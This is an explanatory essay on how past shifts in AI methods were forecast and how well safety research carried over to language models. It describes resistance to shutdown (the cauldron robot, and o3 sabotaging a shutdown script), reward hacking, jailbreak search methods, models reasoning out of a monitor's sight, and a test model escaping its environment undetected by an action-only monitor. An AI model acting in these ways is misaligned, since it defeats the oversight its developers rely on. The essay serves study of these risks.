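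He also attributed AI's slow progress to the limited computing power available to each program. Between 1960 and 1990, computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful, but AI researchers used the gain to get cheaper machines for more people, and a typical AI program still ran at about a million instructions a second. After 1990, the power available to each program doubled every year.

Some of Moravec's remarks about method have held up very well. He expected learning to matter more as computers grew, because programmers could not adjust so many parameters by hand. He imagined large factory computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own, that would learn from large training sets and copy the results into many smaller machines. Training GPT-3 would take about 100 years at 10¹⁴ calculations a second, but only about five weeks on a machine 1,000 times faster.

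Moravec was wrong about who would pay for AI. He thought nobody would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person when millions of people were available, so AI would have to wait for cheap hardware. But as his own point about copying implies, an expensive training run can pay for itself if millions of people use the result. In an exchange about the paper, Hanson and Moravec (1998) discussed whether progress depends on the computer a typical researcher has or on the most powerful one available to any researcher. AlexNet was trained on two gaming cards and GPT-3 on a Microsoft cluster, so a forecaster would have needed a different curve of computing power for each.

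In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec described how his predicted dates had changed. In the mid-1970s he thought a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could produce the necessary computer in ten years. By the end of that decade he expected a supercomputer in about 20 years, and by the mid-1980s a $10,000 machine by 2020 or 2030. He then raised his estimate of the brain's power tenfold, but the date hardly changed because computer prices had fallen faster than he expected.

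His target in the mid-1980s was 10¹³ operations a second. Legg wrote in his 2009 post *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* that a PC with two graphics cards had about that speed. The units are only roughly comparable, but the hardware seems to have arrived at least a decade early. Most vision researchers still considered neural networks outdated at that point.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made a similar forecast from a higher estimate of the brain's computing speed. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. This gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, 200 times Moravec's figure. He expected supercomputers to reach this speed by 2010 and $1,000 computers to reach it around 2023. The forecast for supercomputers was close, since Legg wrote at the end of 2009 that a machine of that speed was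 due in just over a year.

Kurzweil stressed that hardware was necessary but not sufficient. He predicted that in the 2010s computers would learn to read, perhaps using large neural networks combined with other methods, and would then read all the world's literature, which is a fair description of pretraining. But his preferred route to intelligent software was not the one that worked. He favored scanning the brain in detail, eventually with robots the size of blood cells, and copying its design.

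Kurzweil's wider record is hard to judge. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reports that he marked 89 of his 108 predictions for 2009 "entirely correct", and calls the scoring contentious. A commenter on the forum post *assessing kurzweil the results* argued that Kurzweil's 1999 forecast of widespread neural networks deserves credit because most people at the time would have dismissed it.

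Moravec and Kurzweil both correctly expected the growth in computing power to outlast the chips of their day, but they guessed wrong about what would come next. Moravec expected chips to include more and more components based on quantum interference, while Kurzweil favoured three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes. Instead, graphics chips used ordinary silicon and ran many slower processors in parallel.

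### The bitter lesson

In March 2019, a month after GPT-2, the reinforcement learning pioneer Sutton (2019) argued in *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods that make use of more computing power win in the long run, "and by a large margin". He wrote that researchers often build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which is satisfying and helps at first. But the gains level off, and within a few years someone with a faster computer and a simpler method overtakes them. Sutton drew this lesson from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He identified two kinds of method that seem to improve without limit as computing power grows: search, in which a program explores many possibilities, and learning.

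Sutton's advice prepared readers well for GPT-3, which came 14 months later, and for reasoning models, which improved with both more training and more computing time per answer. But he gave no date and described no design. In spring 2019, a reader could have applied the lesson equally well to GPT-2 and to OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2, since both learned with enormous computing power. Only GPT-2 led to the next paradigm.

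Sutton's lesson also fits training on human feedback poorly. Labellers preferred the outputs of a small InstructGPT model to those of a model more than 100 times its size, and the reinforcement learning took very little computing power. The reward model learned people's preferences rather than following hand-written rules, which is arguably in the spirit of Sutton's argument, but a developer who thought only about computing power would have had little reason to hire 40 contractors to label data.

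Sutton cites only methods that succeeded, but large computers have also run methods that lost out to others. Google's 2012 attempt to learn features from unlabelled images is one example.

Sutton attributed the growth in computing power to falling prices, but measurements of training runs show that increased spending also contributed. Sarma and colleagues cite Epoch AI's finding that the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year. This is much faster than individual chips improved, because developers also bought more chips and ran them for longer. A forecast based only on chip prices would therefore have predicted today's models many years too late.

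### How often progress leaves its trend

Forecasting from a trend works only if progress usually stays on it. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) collected 38 historical trends, such as the heights of buildings and the speed of Atlantic crossings. It measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, if a record of 600 has been rising by 2 a year and stands at 800 five years later, it has made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years.

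Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one jump of ten years or more, and twelve had one of more than a century that clearly broke with the earlier trend. The researchers had looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so they treat these figures as a loose upper limit. Even in this sample, only about 1.4% of new data points were clear jumps of more than a century.

AlexNet put ImageNet results about 3.4 years ahead of the previous rate of progress, well short of a ten-year jump. The winning error rate fell by 2.4 percentage points between 2010 and 2011, then by 10.5 points the next year, when AlexNet won. That is about 4.4 years of progress in one year. The ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018 contain no ten-year jump either. A new method can evidently take over a field without moving its main measure very far from the trend. But the earlier ImageNet trend is based on only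 two results, so this is weak evidence about AI.

At least one of the large jumps was predictable. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes how the first intercontinental missile, in 1957, cut the time to send a weapon from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. Rockets had been improving faster than aircraft, but they did not count towards the record until they could fly that far. A missile with that range has to travel very fast, so the record was bound to jump once rockets could make the trip.

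Neural networks were in a similar position in 2011. A forecaster who extended ImageNet's record would have expected an error of about 23% in 2012, because no deep network had yet entered the contest. The speed at which networks were improving on traffic signs and handwriting was a better clue. The comparison with missiles is only partial, because physics fixes the speed a missile needs, while nobody knew how many labelled photographs a network would need.

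Other jumps surprised even theorists. Physicists thought their theory ruled out superconductivity at more than about 30 degrees above absolute zero. In 1987 a new ceramic material superconducted above 90 degrees on the same scale, and from then on the record temperature rose about 14 times as fast as before.

### An example with base rates

Each of the five shifts had a small group of committed supporters, but so did many ideas that failed. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 failed ideas had such supporters. Five of the 25 ideas with committed supporters would then have succeeded, so an idea with such support would have a 20% chance of success.

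Now suppose that results kept improving with more computing power for four of the five successes but only four of the 20 failures. Eight ideas then have both signals, and four of them succeeded, so the chance of success rises to 50%. For an idea with committed supporters but no such improvement, the chance falls to one in 17, or about 6%. If 16 of the 20 failures had shown the improvement, it would be equally common among successes and failures, and the chance would stay at 20%.

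The result depends heavily on how many failures people have forgotten, and nobody knows that number. With 100 failed ideas instead of 20, support alone would imply about a 5% chance of success. If a fifth of those failures had also kept improving with more computing power, the two signals together would imply about 17%.

A third signal, such as success on a second task, could raise the figure again, but probably by less than it would on its own. Methods that improve with computing power often work on new tasks too, so the two signals partly overlap.

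### Three ways to read the record

No signal in the table was right about direction, mechanism, date and consequence together, and failed ideas also had eminent supporters and large budgets. The case for calling the shifts unforeseeable is strongest for the transformer and weak for large-scale training, given OpenAI's 2019 forecast and Kaplan's formula.

Insiders' confidence was also an unreliable signal. Hinton, Sutskever, Christiano and Noam Brown all expected their methods to matter before most of their colleagues did, but they were working to make those forecasts come true, and equally confident insiders have been wrong. Muehlhauser quotes the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 40. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would be designing better machines by 1978, and by 1970 he had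 moved the date to about 1994.

Most of the evidence suggests that people could foresee progress from trends, but not the form it would take. Moravec and Kurzweil were roughly right about hardware decades ahead, and they named learning and neural networks among the likely methods, but they could not say which design would win. More recent measurements also follow fairly regular curves. Sarma and colleagues report that the length of tasks AI systems can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every seven months, over a period that includes the arrival of reasoning models.

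This reading has exceptions. No trend in computing power implied that human feedback would be useful. *STaR* had already described most of the method behind reasoning models in 2022. A well-read outsider in mid-2023 could have put the right method on a short list, but would have had little reason to rank it above the others.

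## How earlier safety research fared when the methods changed

AI safety researchers found the next paradigm as hard to foresee as everyone else did. This difficulty mattered more to them because many were trying to make systems safe before anyone had built them. Only some of their work proved useful for language models.

The question, method and specific results of a piece of safety research can fare differently when the field changes. The 2017 experiments with human feedback tested how to train a program towards a goal that no formula measures. Developers of chat assistants took up the same question and the method of training a reward model, but had no use for the specific result, a simulated robot that could do a backflip.

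| Line of work | System it assumed | Question | Method | Specific results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of idealised agents | A perfectly consistent goal-seeker | Carried over | Mostly did not | Still true, little used |
| "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" | Agents trained by reinforcement learning | Carried over | Partly | Mostly early proposals |
| Adversarial examples | Image classifiers | Carried over | Carried over with changes | Mostly did not |
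| Interpretability | Convolutional image networks | Carried over | Partly | Mostly did not |
| Reading chains of thought | Language models that reason in writing | Carried over from older work | Works, but less dependably | Already changing |

### Christiano's argument and the case against it

In November 2016, seven months before the transformer, Paul Christiano argued that researchers could usefully start alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, before they knew what advanced AI would look like. He wanted the largest share of this research to go to "prosaic AGI", meaning general AI built from known techniques, without new ideas about how intelligence works. He put the chance that AGI would be built this way at more than 10%, partly because learning algorithms with plenty of data and computing power had done surprisingly well for 30 years.

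Christiano thought that not knowing the details of the design reduced the value of safety research less than people assumed. Suppose four designs are equally likely and each needs its own safety method. A researcher who picks one has a 25% chance of being right, so an hour of work today is worth at least a quarter of an hour of work done after the design is known. Christiano expected the real loss to be smaller, because the safety proposals of the time hardly depended on the choice of network.

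His case was stronger if powerful AI might arrive soon. He guessed that an hour of safety research mattered about ten times as much if it arrived within 15 years, and an early arrival made it more likely to be built with known techniques. Even if early arrival had only a 20% chance, it would account for about 71% of the value of working now, since its weight would be 0.2 × 10 = 2, compared with 0.8 for a later arrival.

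Some researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, objected that nobody could make prosaic AGI safe without a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano replied that it is very hard to show that a problem has no solution. If this one had none, he added, people needed to find out early, because they would then have to agree to build AI differently.

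Another researcher, writing after a safety workshop, objected that the techniques might not last. Safety researchers could be studying the wrong problem, like the city planners of the 1890s who worried about horse manure before cars made it irrelevant. Or they could be studying the right problem but developing a solution tied to current technology. Collisions were a danger with both horses and cars, but the remedies for a runaway horse had little in common with airbags. *Discussion on the machine learning approach to AI safety*, notes from a session that Jan Leike helped run at a London conference, addressed this "paradigmatic gap".

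Ten years later, Christiano's bet looks good. The leading models of 2026 are still neural networks that developers train with gradient descent. He was less accurate about how developers would use those techniques, because he expected them to rely mainly on reinforcement learning and did not discuss pretraining on text. The other researcher expected most of the field's basic assumptions to be obsolete "within decades", so that forecast could still come true.

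### The theory of idealised agents

MIRI's best-known work in the mid-2010s assumed no particular technology. It studied an agent that has a precise goal and always picks the action with the highest expected utility:

expected utility of an action = Σ (probability of each outcome × value of that outcome)

MIRI's talk *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome* used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. Suppose a robot doing the same job has a utility of 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is not. With invented numbers, it might be 99% sure that the cauldron is full after ten buckets and 99.5% sure after eleven. The eleventh bucket raises its expected utility from 0.99 to 0.995, so it keeps pouring, and nothing in its goal penalizes flooding the floor. The robot also gets a higher expected utility by stopping anyone who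 tries to switch it off while the cauldron is half full.

MIRI's researchers looked for a mathematical way to keep such agents from resisting being switched off. One idea was to compensate the agent for being switched off, so that it expected the same utility either way and had no reason to resist. In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues showed that this was not enough, because an agent that is indifferent to the switch also has no reason to keep it working.

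The question of whether an AI would resist being shut down remained relevant after the methods changed. In 2025 Palisade Research found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 sometimes sabotaged a script meant to shut it down, even when told to allow the shutdown. The model may simply have learned in training to finish tasks, so this does not show that it reasons like the cauldron robot.

The method has been much harder to use because nobody writes a language model's goal as a formula, so there is no obvious place to add the compensation. MIRI's theorems, including a 2016 result on assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before they are proved, are still true but have had little visible effect on how companies train models.

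MIRI's 2016 talk *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* described a second programme alongside this theory, which assumed that future AI might resemble the machine learning of the day. The plan by Taylor et al. (2016) covered eight research areas and required solutions to work for far more capable systems. A solution therefore could not depend on the system failing to discover some fact or think of some strategy.

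### The cleaning robot of 2016

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, started from machine learning as it then existed. Their co-authors included Christiano and John Schulman, who later led the team behind ChatGPT. They described five ways in which an office-cleaning robot might cause an accident:

- It knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route (side effects).
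- It switches off its own vision so that it sees no mess (reward hacking).
- It throws away somebody's phone because asking about every object would take too long (scalable supervision).
- It tries putting a wet mop in an electrical socket (safe exploration).
- It learns habits in an office that are dangerous in a factory (distributional shift).

Amodei and colleagues wrote mainly about reinforcement learning agents and systems trained on labelled examples. They added that these were "not the only possible paradigms" and expected similar problems in others.

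That expectation has held up best for reward hacking, which affected OpenAI's 2020 summarisation models and later led DeepSeek to avoid learned reward models when training its models to reason. Scalable supervision also remained relevant, and was a large part of why researchers developed RLHF.

The proposed remedies for side effects did less well. One was to penalise a robot according to how far the world had moved from its starting state. Amodei and colleagues saw at once that such a robot would also try to stop everyone else from changing anything. They considered comparing the world with how it would look if the robot had done nothing, but suddenly doing nothing can be dangerous too. A third idea was to penalise the robot's influence, using a measure from information theory. By that measure, a button that cuts off power to a million homes counts as a single bit, because the robot can only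 press it or not.

All three remedies need a usable description of the state of the world. A simulated room has one, but it is hard to measure the difference between a world where a chatbot has sent an email and one where it hasn't.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also became less relevant and then more relevant as the methods changed. Amodei and colleagues thought that systems that only make recommendations had fairly limited potential for harm, and that more autonomy would make accidents more likely. GPT-3 and the first ChatGPT mostly produced text, so in 2022 it seemed strange to worry about the paper's example of a cleaning robot putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. By 2026, companies were using language models as agents that act on real computer systems, and what an agent may safely try was a practical question again.

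### Adversarial examples

In 2013, a year after AlexNet's win, Christian Szegedy, Ilya Sutskever and colleagues found that changes too small for a person to notice could make AlexNet mislabel a photograph. After one such change, the network classified a picture of a school bus as an ostrich. Researchers call an input altered in this way an adversarial example.

Part of the explanation is that small changes add up. Suppose a very simple network multiplies each of 150,528 pixel values by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 and adds the results. Changing every pixel by 0.007, on a scale from 0 to 1, is almost invisible. If the changes are random, they mostly cancel out and typically move the total by about 0.03. If an attacker gives each change the same sign as its weight, the changes all move the total in the same direction, by 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.007, or about 10.5.

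Research on adversarial examples became a large field, and it assumed that an input consists of numbers that can change slightly. In text, the size of an edit is a poor guide to how much the meaning changes. Adding two letters to "safe" gives "unsafe", while someone can rewrite an entire paragraph without changing its meaning. Researchers had proved for some image classifiers that no change below a certain size could alter the label. Those proofs do not help with chatbots, because there is no agreed way to measure the size of a change in meaning.

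The question was still useful, and so was the general approach of searching for the worst possible input. For language models, the closest counterpart to such an input is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues adapted gradient-based search to text and found jailbreaks that also worked on models they had not used in the search. The same year, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that the older attacks worked on language models that accept images, which did not exist when researchers found those attacks.

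Defences have improved, though none is complete. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. Its testers got around the safeguards of every system they tried, but the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works generally, rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours.

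### Looking inside the network

Interpretability researchers try to work out what the parts of a network compute. Their early successes were on convolutional image networks. In 2020 Chris Olah, who had co-written "Concrete Problems", and colleagues at OpenAI described neurons that detect curves, and one that detects cars by combining windows in the upper part of an image with wheels in the lower part. To see what a neuron responded to, researchers often started from random noise and adjusted the pixels to maximize the neuron's output.

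Researchers could not learn from those curve detectors how a language model completes a sentence, and they could not adjust a word gradually as they could a pixel. They still aimed to find meaningful parts and trace the connections between them. In 2021 and 2022 Olah and others, by then at Anthropic, found a simple mechanism in transformers. One attention head records which token came before each token. A later head finds an earlier copy of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Okafor", the two heads help the model write "Okafor" after the next "Mrs".

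Researchers studying image networks found that some neurons responded to several unrelated things, such as cats' faces and the fronts of cars. This was a useful warning, because language models have the same problem. It probably arises because a network can store more concepts than it has neurons if only a few concepts are active at once. Compressed sensing, a closely related idea, never became dominant in machine learning, but it helped researchers understand deep learning.

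In 2024 Anthropic trained a second network to separate these mixed signals in its model Claude 3 Sonnet. One pattern represented the Golden Gate Bridge, whether the bridge appeared in English, in another language or in a picture. When the researchers strengthened that pattern, the model kept mentioning the bridge.

That is still far from checking whether an AI agent is planning something harmful. Reasoning models give researchers more to check, because they can produce thousands of tokens on one problem. In 2025 a group that included several interpretability researchers wrote that reliable tools for overseeing agents would need further breakthroughs.

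### What safety researchers were studying in 2020

In their 2020 study, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues examined whether safety research covered the right kinds of AI. *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics*, a 2019 forerunner by Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, had noted that papers usually pair one safety issue with one paradigm, such as interruptibility with reinforcement learning. This makes it easy to mistake a property of the paradigm for a property of AI in general. Two of the researchers also led a project at Cambridge's CSER, *Paradigms of Artificial General Intelligence and Their Associated Risks*, which started from the view that risks differ greatly between paradigms.

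A 2020 study used research papers and media articles from AITopics, a collection run by the main American AI association. It examined how the safety papers were spread across techniques and artefacts (kinds of system). It concluded that safety research leaned heavily towards certain paradigms and did too little to anticipate future ones, and it recommended that researchers state which techniques and artefacts each safety issue applied to.

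A count of papers measures how much attention a topic received but doesn't predict whether the work will transfer to new methods. The human-feedback experiments of 2017 would count as reinforcement learning on games and robots, and they transferred very well. The advice to state assumptions still seems sound, because a reader in 2020 could then have seen that a proof about pixel changes applied only to systems that take pixels as input.

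Another count from the same year, *AI safety* (2020), found strong growth in research on adversarial robustness. It also identified reward hacking and interruptibility as small topics likely to grow, which was a good forecast. It was less accurate about techniques. Three months before GPT-3, it named fuzzy systems and knowledge-based systems, which include expert systems, as emerging supplements to deep learning.

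Later reviews suggest the concentration has continued. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) put adversarial attacks and robust classification in the largest group of safety methods. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) found only two company papers on alternatives to deep learning that might be safer by design. Deep learning remained the dominant method, so the companies' choice to focus on it was not obviously a mistake.

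### Reading chains of thought

Reasoning models gave safety researchers a tool they had not planned for. A model that works through a problem in English leaves a record that a person or another AI system can search for signs of bad intentions. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by 41 researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, AISI and elsewhere, made the case for monitoring this record in July 2025, ten months after o1. It called such monitoring an opportunity that might not last.

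Their main argument is that a transformer passes information up through its layers and can return a result to the first layer only by writing it out as a token. If, as a simplification, each of a model's 100 layers does one step of reasoning, a problem that needs 1,000 steps in a row would force the model to write out intermediate results and read them back at least nine times. On easier problems the model doesn't have to write anything down, though it often does anyway.

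A reasoning model's written reasoning is readable because models learn to use words in the ordinary way during pretraining. It can also be fairly candid, because developers usually reward only the final answer, which puts less pressure on the model to hide anything in its reasoning. Earlier models that wrote out their steps when prompted had learned to make all their text look helpful and harmless. Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote "Let's hack" before cheating on a task.

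They also listed ways in which developers could lose the ability to monitor a model's reasoning. Much more reinforcement learning might push the written reasoning away from normal English. Training the reasoning itself to look good could make it a worse guide to what the model was doing. New designs might let models do long reasoning internally, without writing it out. They asked developers to measure how well monitoring works, publish the results, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. They warned that harmless-looking reasoning does not prove a model is safe.

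This could never be a permanent solution under the condition MIRI's researchers set in 2016, because it works only while the model lacks a particular ability. Korbak and colleagues would probably agree, since they recommended it as an additional layer of protection.

### Less dependable by late 2026

The evidence was still encouraging in March 2026, when OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models were poor at controlling what they wrote while reasoning. But in May, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues forecast that the foundations of oversight would probably erode unless somebody intervened. Their report for AISI, *Loss of Oversight*, drew on 25 expert interviews.

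In September, safety researchers said that OpenAI's new model, Astra, seemed to do less of its reasoning in visible text. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had co-written the 2025 position paper. Mills (2026) added in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that models may be getting safer even as they become harder to monitor.

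On 10 November, Pachocki and his colleagues at OpenAI published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). It found that models reason better without writing out their steps when their underlying language model predicts text better, and that some design changes further improve this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can also give a model more control over its chain of thought. OpenAI called these measures imperfect, but concluded that chains of thought will become harder to monitor as models grow more capable.

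The first of these findings is awkward because pretraining is meant to make models predict text better. Researchers often express how well a model predicts text as perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. The 2020 scaling law gives a perplexity of about 10 for a model of GPT-2's size and about 5 for one of GPT-3's size. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collected evidence that models with lower perplexity are consistently better at reasoning without writing out their steps. If that holds, the improvement that made large language models useful also makes their reasoning harder to read.

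The same post mentions reports that Astra is a looped transformer, which runs information through the same layers several times before writing each token. If the 100-layer model in the earlier example ran through its layers four times, it could take 400 steps between tokens and would have to pass its results through its text only twice instead of nine times.

AISI's own measurements followed on 2 December. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives some of the figures. Without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models were also better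 at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when testers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests do not show how often models leave content out without being told to.

Watching only what a model does is not an easy substitute for reading what it writes. AISI tested a monitor that saw only the model's actions. When a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 tried to escape a weakly protected test environment, it succeeded undetected 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This version had its safeguards switched off but still refused in 64% of all runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

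AISI still considers monitoring useful, but it saw no sign that the trend would reverse by itself. Developers may be able to slow it. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a training method that encourages a chain of thought to keep information relevant to the model's final output. On three benchmarks, the method helped monitors predict how safely a model would behave. It differs from training the reasoning to look harmless, which Korbak and colleagues had warned against, but companies would have to choose to use it.

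## How safety research can prepare for an unknown method

Safety researchers have to divide their time between existing models and models nobody has designed yet. The right division depends mainly on how likely another shift is and how much of today's work would still apply after it.

### Whether experts expect another shift

Many academic researchers think that AGI would need an unknown method. AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025) describes a review by 24 researchers for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), who also surveyed 475 people. About 76% of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current approaches" would produce AGI. Fortune (2025) compared this result with the forecasts of company heads, including Dario Amodei's that AGI could come as early as 2026.

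About two-thirds of respondents were academics and 19% worked for companies, according to van der Weij. Respondents chose which topics to answer, and only 31% took the questions on AI with a physical body (AAAI, 2025), so the 76% may represent fewer than 475 people. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the panel thought that existing systems planned poorly over long periods, could not keep learning and lacked a human-like memory for events. Planning has improved a great deal since then.

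Safety researchers were more inclined to expect continuity. In 2024, the safety research organisation FAR AI published *Big Picture AI Safety*, based on 17 interviews from the previous year or so. Seven interviewees expected the first human-level AI to be roughly a scaled-up language model with some changes, and four expected something quite different. Adam Gleave, one of those four, pointed out that developers might run out of training data first. Only four interviewees discussed neural networks, and three of them expected human-level AI to use them in some form. The sample was small and included nobody from MIRI, whose researchers had been among the most doubtful about current methods.

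### The candidates and their money

Continual learning would let a model keep learning after release. The weights of today's models mostly stay fixed, so an assistant can repeat an earlier mistake unless somebody adds a note to its input. Noeri, a company founded by the Stanford professors Yejin Choi and Carlos Guestrin, is pursuing the related idea of self-improving AI. Dina (2026), in *Noeri raises $110m from Menlo and Nvidia for self-improving AI*, reported its launch in November.

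A model that reasons in hidden states would work through a problem in its internal numbers instead of in words. In the FAR AI interviews, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that general AI might need this, because people also think in images and intuitions. If OpenAI's Astra is a looped transformer, as some reports suggest, a large laboratory is already funding a version of this idea.

World models predict how a physical scene will change, such as where a cup will land if a robot knocks it off a table. Yann LeCun left Meta to build them at AMI Labs. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports his argument that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. Some language researchers have changed direction too. AP's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) describes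 Louis Castricato, who began to feel he was reaching a dead end in his eighth year of studying language models. Amazon and the investment arms of Nvidia and AMD have invested in Odyssey, another world-model company, according to The Irish Times' *Amazon backs AI start-up developing models to simulate physical world* (2026).

Other companies, including Flourish and Flapping Airplanes, want AI to run on less energy or learn from less data, as brains do (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*). Flapping Airplanes has no product yet, and part of its work is software that gets more performance from existing Nvidia chips, which would also help current methods.

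| Company | Aim | Money by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flapping Airplanes | Training with less data and computing power | $1.18 billion |
| AMI Labs | World models | About $1 billion |
| Flourish | Brain-inspired AI that uses less energy | Reportedly seeking about $500 million in May |
| Odyssey | World models | $310 million |
| Noeri | Self-improving AI | $110 million |

The figure for Odyssey comes from *Odyssey raises $310M at $1.45B valuation to transform AI model simulation* (Dotson, 2026). Even if Flourish raised everything it wanted, the five together would have about $3.1 billion. According to Radical Ventures' *The Rise of the NeoLab* (2026), the leading laboratories have raised nearly $400 billion, or about 130 times as much.

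Broader counts of new research companies give much larger totals. Rosenberg and Kotite, partners at Radical Ventures, put the money raised by researcher-led laboratories since 2024 at more than $40 billion. Another investor, Leonis Capital, counted $94.3 billion for 119 laboratories, according to 新浪科技's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026). Both counts include companies that build fairly conventional models, so neither measures how much investors have bet on a successor. Leonis also found that investors often priced these companies as if bidding for the researchers, so a high valuation may be weak evidence that the method works.

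### How long the current method might last

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander replies to people who say that AGI must be far away because it needs a new paradigm. He asks how big a change they have in mind. LeCun thinks AGI may still use deep learning but not language models, while Gary Marcus, another critic, expects a mixture of deep learning and something else.

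Alexander relies on Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so he expects about nine more years before an equally large advance. He dates modern deep learning to 2010, which gives sixteen. This formula produces his estimates:

chance that a method of age a lasts at least t more years = a / (a + t)

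The chance that a method of age a lasts another t years is one half when t equals a, and three-quarters when t is a third of a. A nine-year-old method therefore has a one-in-four chance of being overtaken within three years.

| Method | Age in 2026 | Even chance of a successor within | One-in-four chance within | Chance within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models | 2 years | 2 years | 8 months | 71% |
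| Transformer language models | 9 years | 9 years | 3 years | 36% |
| Deep learning | 16 years | 16 years | 5 years 4 months | 24% |

The formula follows from assuming that today is a random moment in the method's life, so the fraction of its life already used up, F, is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. If the method is nine years old, its whole life is 9/F years. It will last at least three more years if 9/F is 12 or more, which means that F is at most 0.75. The chance of that is 75%. The same reasoning gives the transformer a 10% chance of lasting another 81 years.

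This estimate assumes we know nothing about a method except its age. It also depends heavily on what counts as a shift. Four shifts followed AlexNet in 14 years. If more arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in the next three years is about 58%. But the latest of the four added to language models without replacing them, so they would not meet LeCun's standard.

AI-driven research could make the rule unreliable, because the rule is based on calendar years and research effort may matter more. Suppose research effort has doubled every two years since 2017 and continues to do so, and that new ideas don't get harder to find. The field would then put in about as much effort in the next two years as in the previous nine. Applying the formula to effort would put the even chance at about two years and the one-in-four chance at ten months.

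New ideas probably get harder to find. Alexander argues that growing numbers of researchers usually offset this, so the time between advances stays roughly constant. He expects AI to shorten that time and treats his figures as an upper limit on the wait. He also thinks a new method would spread faster than the transformer did, because developers already have the computers to scale it up.

However, one of his own arguments points the other way. As long as bigger language models keep getting better, laboratories have little reason to risk money on a replacement. AI researchers might then spend most of their effort improving the current method, which would keep it in use longer. The one-in-four figure is best taken as a reason not to assume that a replacement is either impossible or certain.

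### How much language-model research would transfer

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who expects the next paradigm to resemble the learning methods of the human brain, thinks much of today's safety work would apply poorly to it. He bases this view, in Byrnes (2025), *Foom & Doom 2*, on where a system gets its abilities. A language model acquires most of them by learning to predict human text, and it picks up human habits, including decent ones, from that text. A brain-like system would instead learn through reinforcement learning from a reward that programmers write in code.

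Byrnes gives the example of seeing a man queue for ice cream. An observer with no social instincts would learn that queueing leads to ice cream, but would feel no urge to join in or be polite. Byrnes expects a brain-like AI to observe people this way and treat them as means to its reward, unless somebody finds a reward that makes it care about them, which nobody knows how to do.

Byrnes estimates that 99% of a language model's competent behaviour comes from imitation. In his made-up example, a model's chance of writing a difficult proof rises from 10⁻⁵⁰ to 0.1% in pretraining and then to 30% in later training. Pretraining therefore supplies 47 of the increase's about 49.5 factors of ten, or 95%. But he warns that more reinforcement learning could weaken the influence of human text on language models.

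In the comments, Greenblatt replied that RLHF, interpretability and control could transfer straightforwardly to a new method. (Control means limiting the damage an AI could do even if it were working against its developers.) He expects such a method to use language models as components at first and to produce weaker systems before AGI, which would give researchers time to adapt their tools.

There are other reasons to expect safety research to transfer to a new method. A test that sends a system questions and reads its answers does not depend on what is inside the system. Researchers could repeat many experiments on a new design, such as training a model to have a hidden goal and checking whether auditors can find it. Trustworthy language models could also help monitor a successor. But a questionnaire that detects flattery in language models may not reveal anything useful about a system that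 learned its behavior in another way, even if the test runs without errors.

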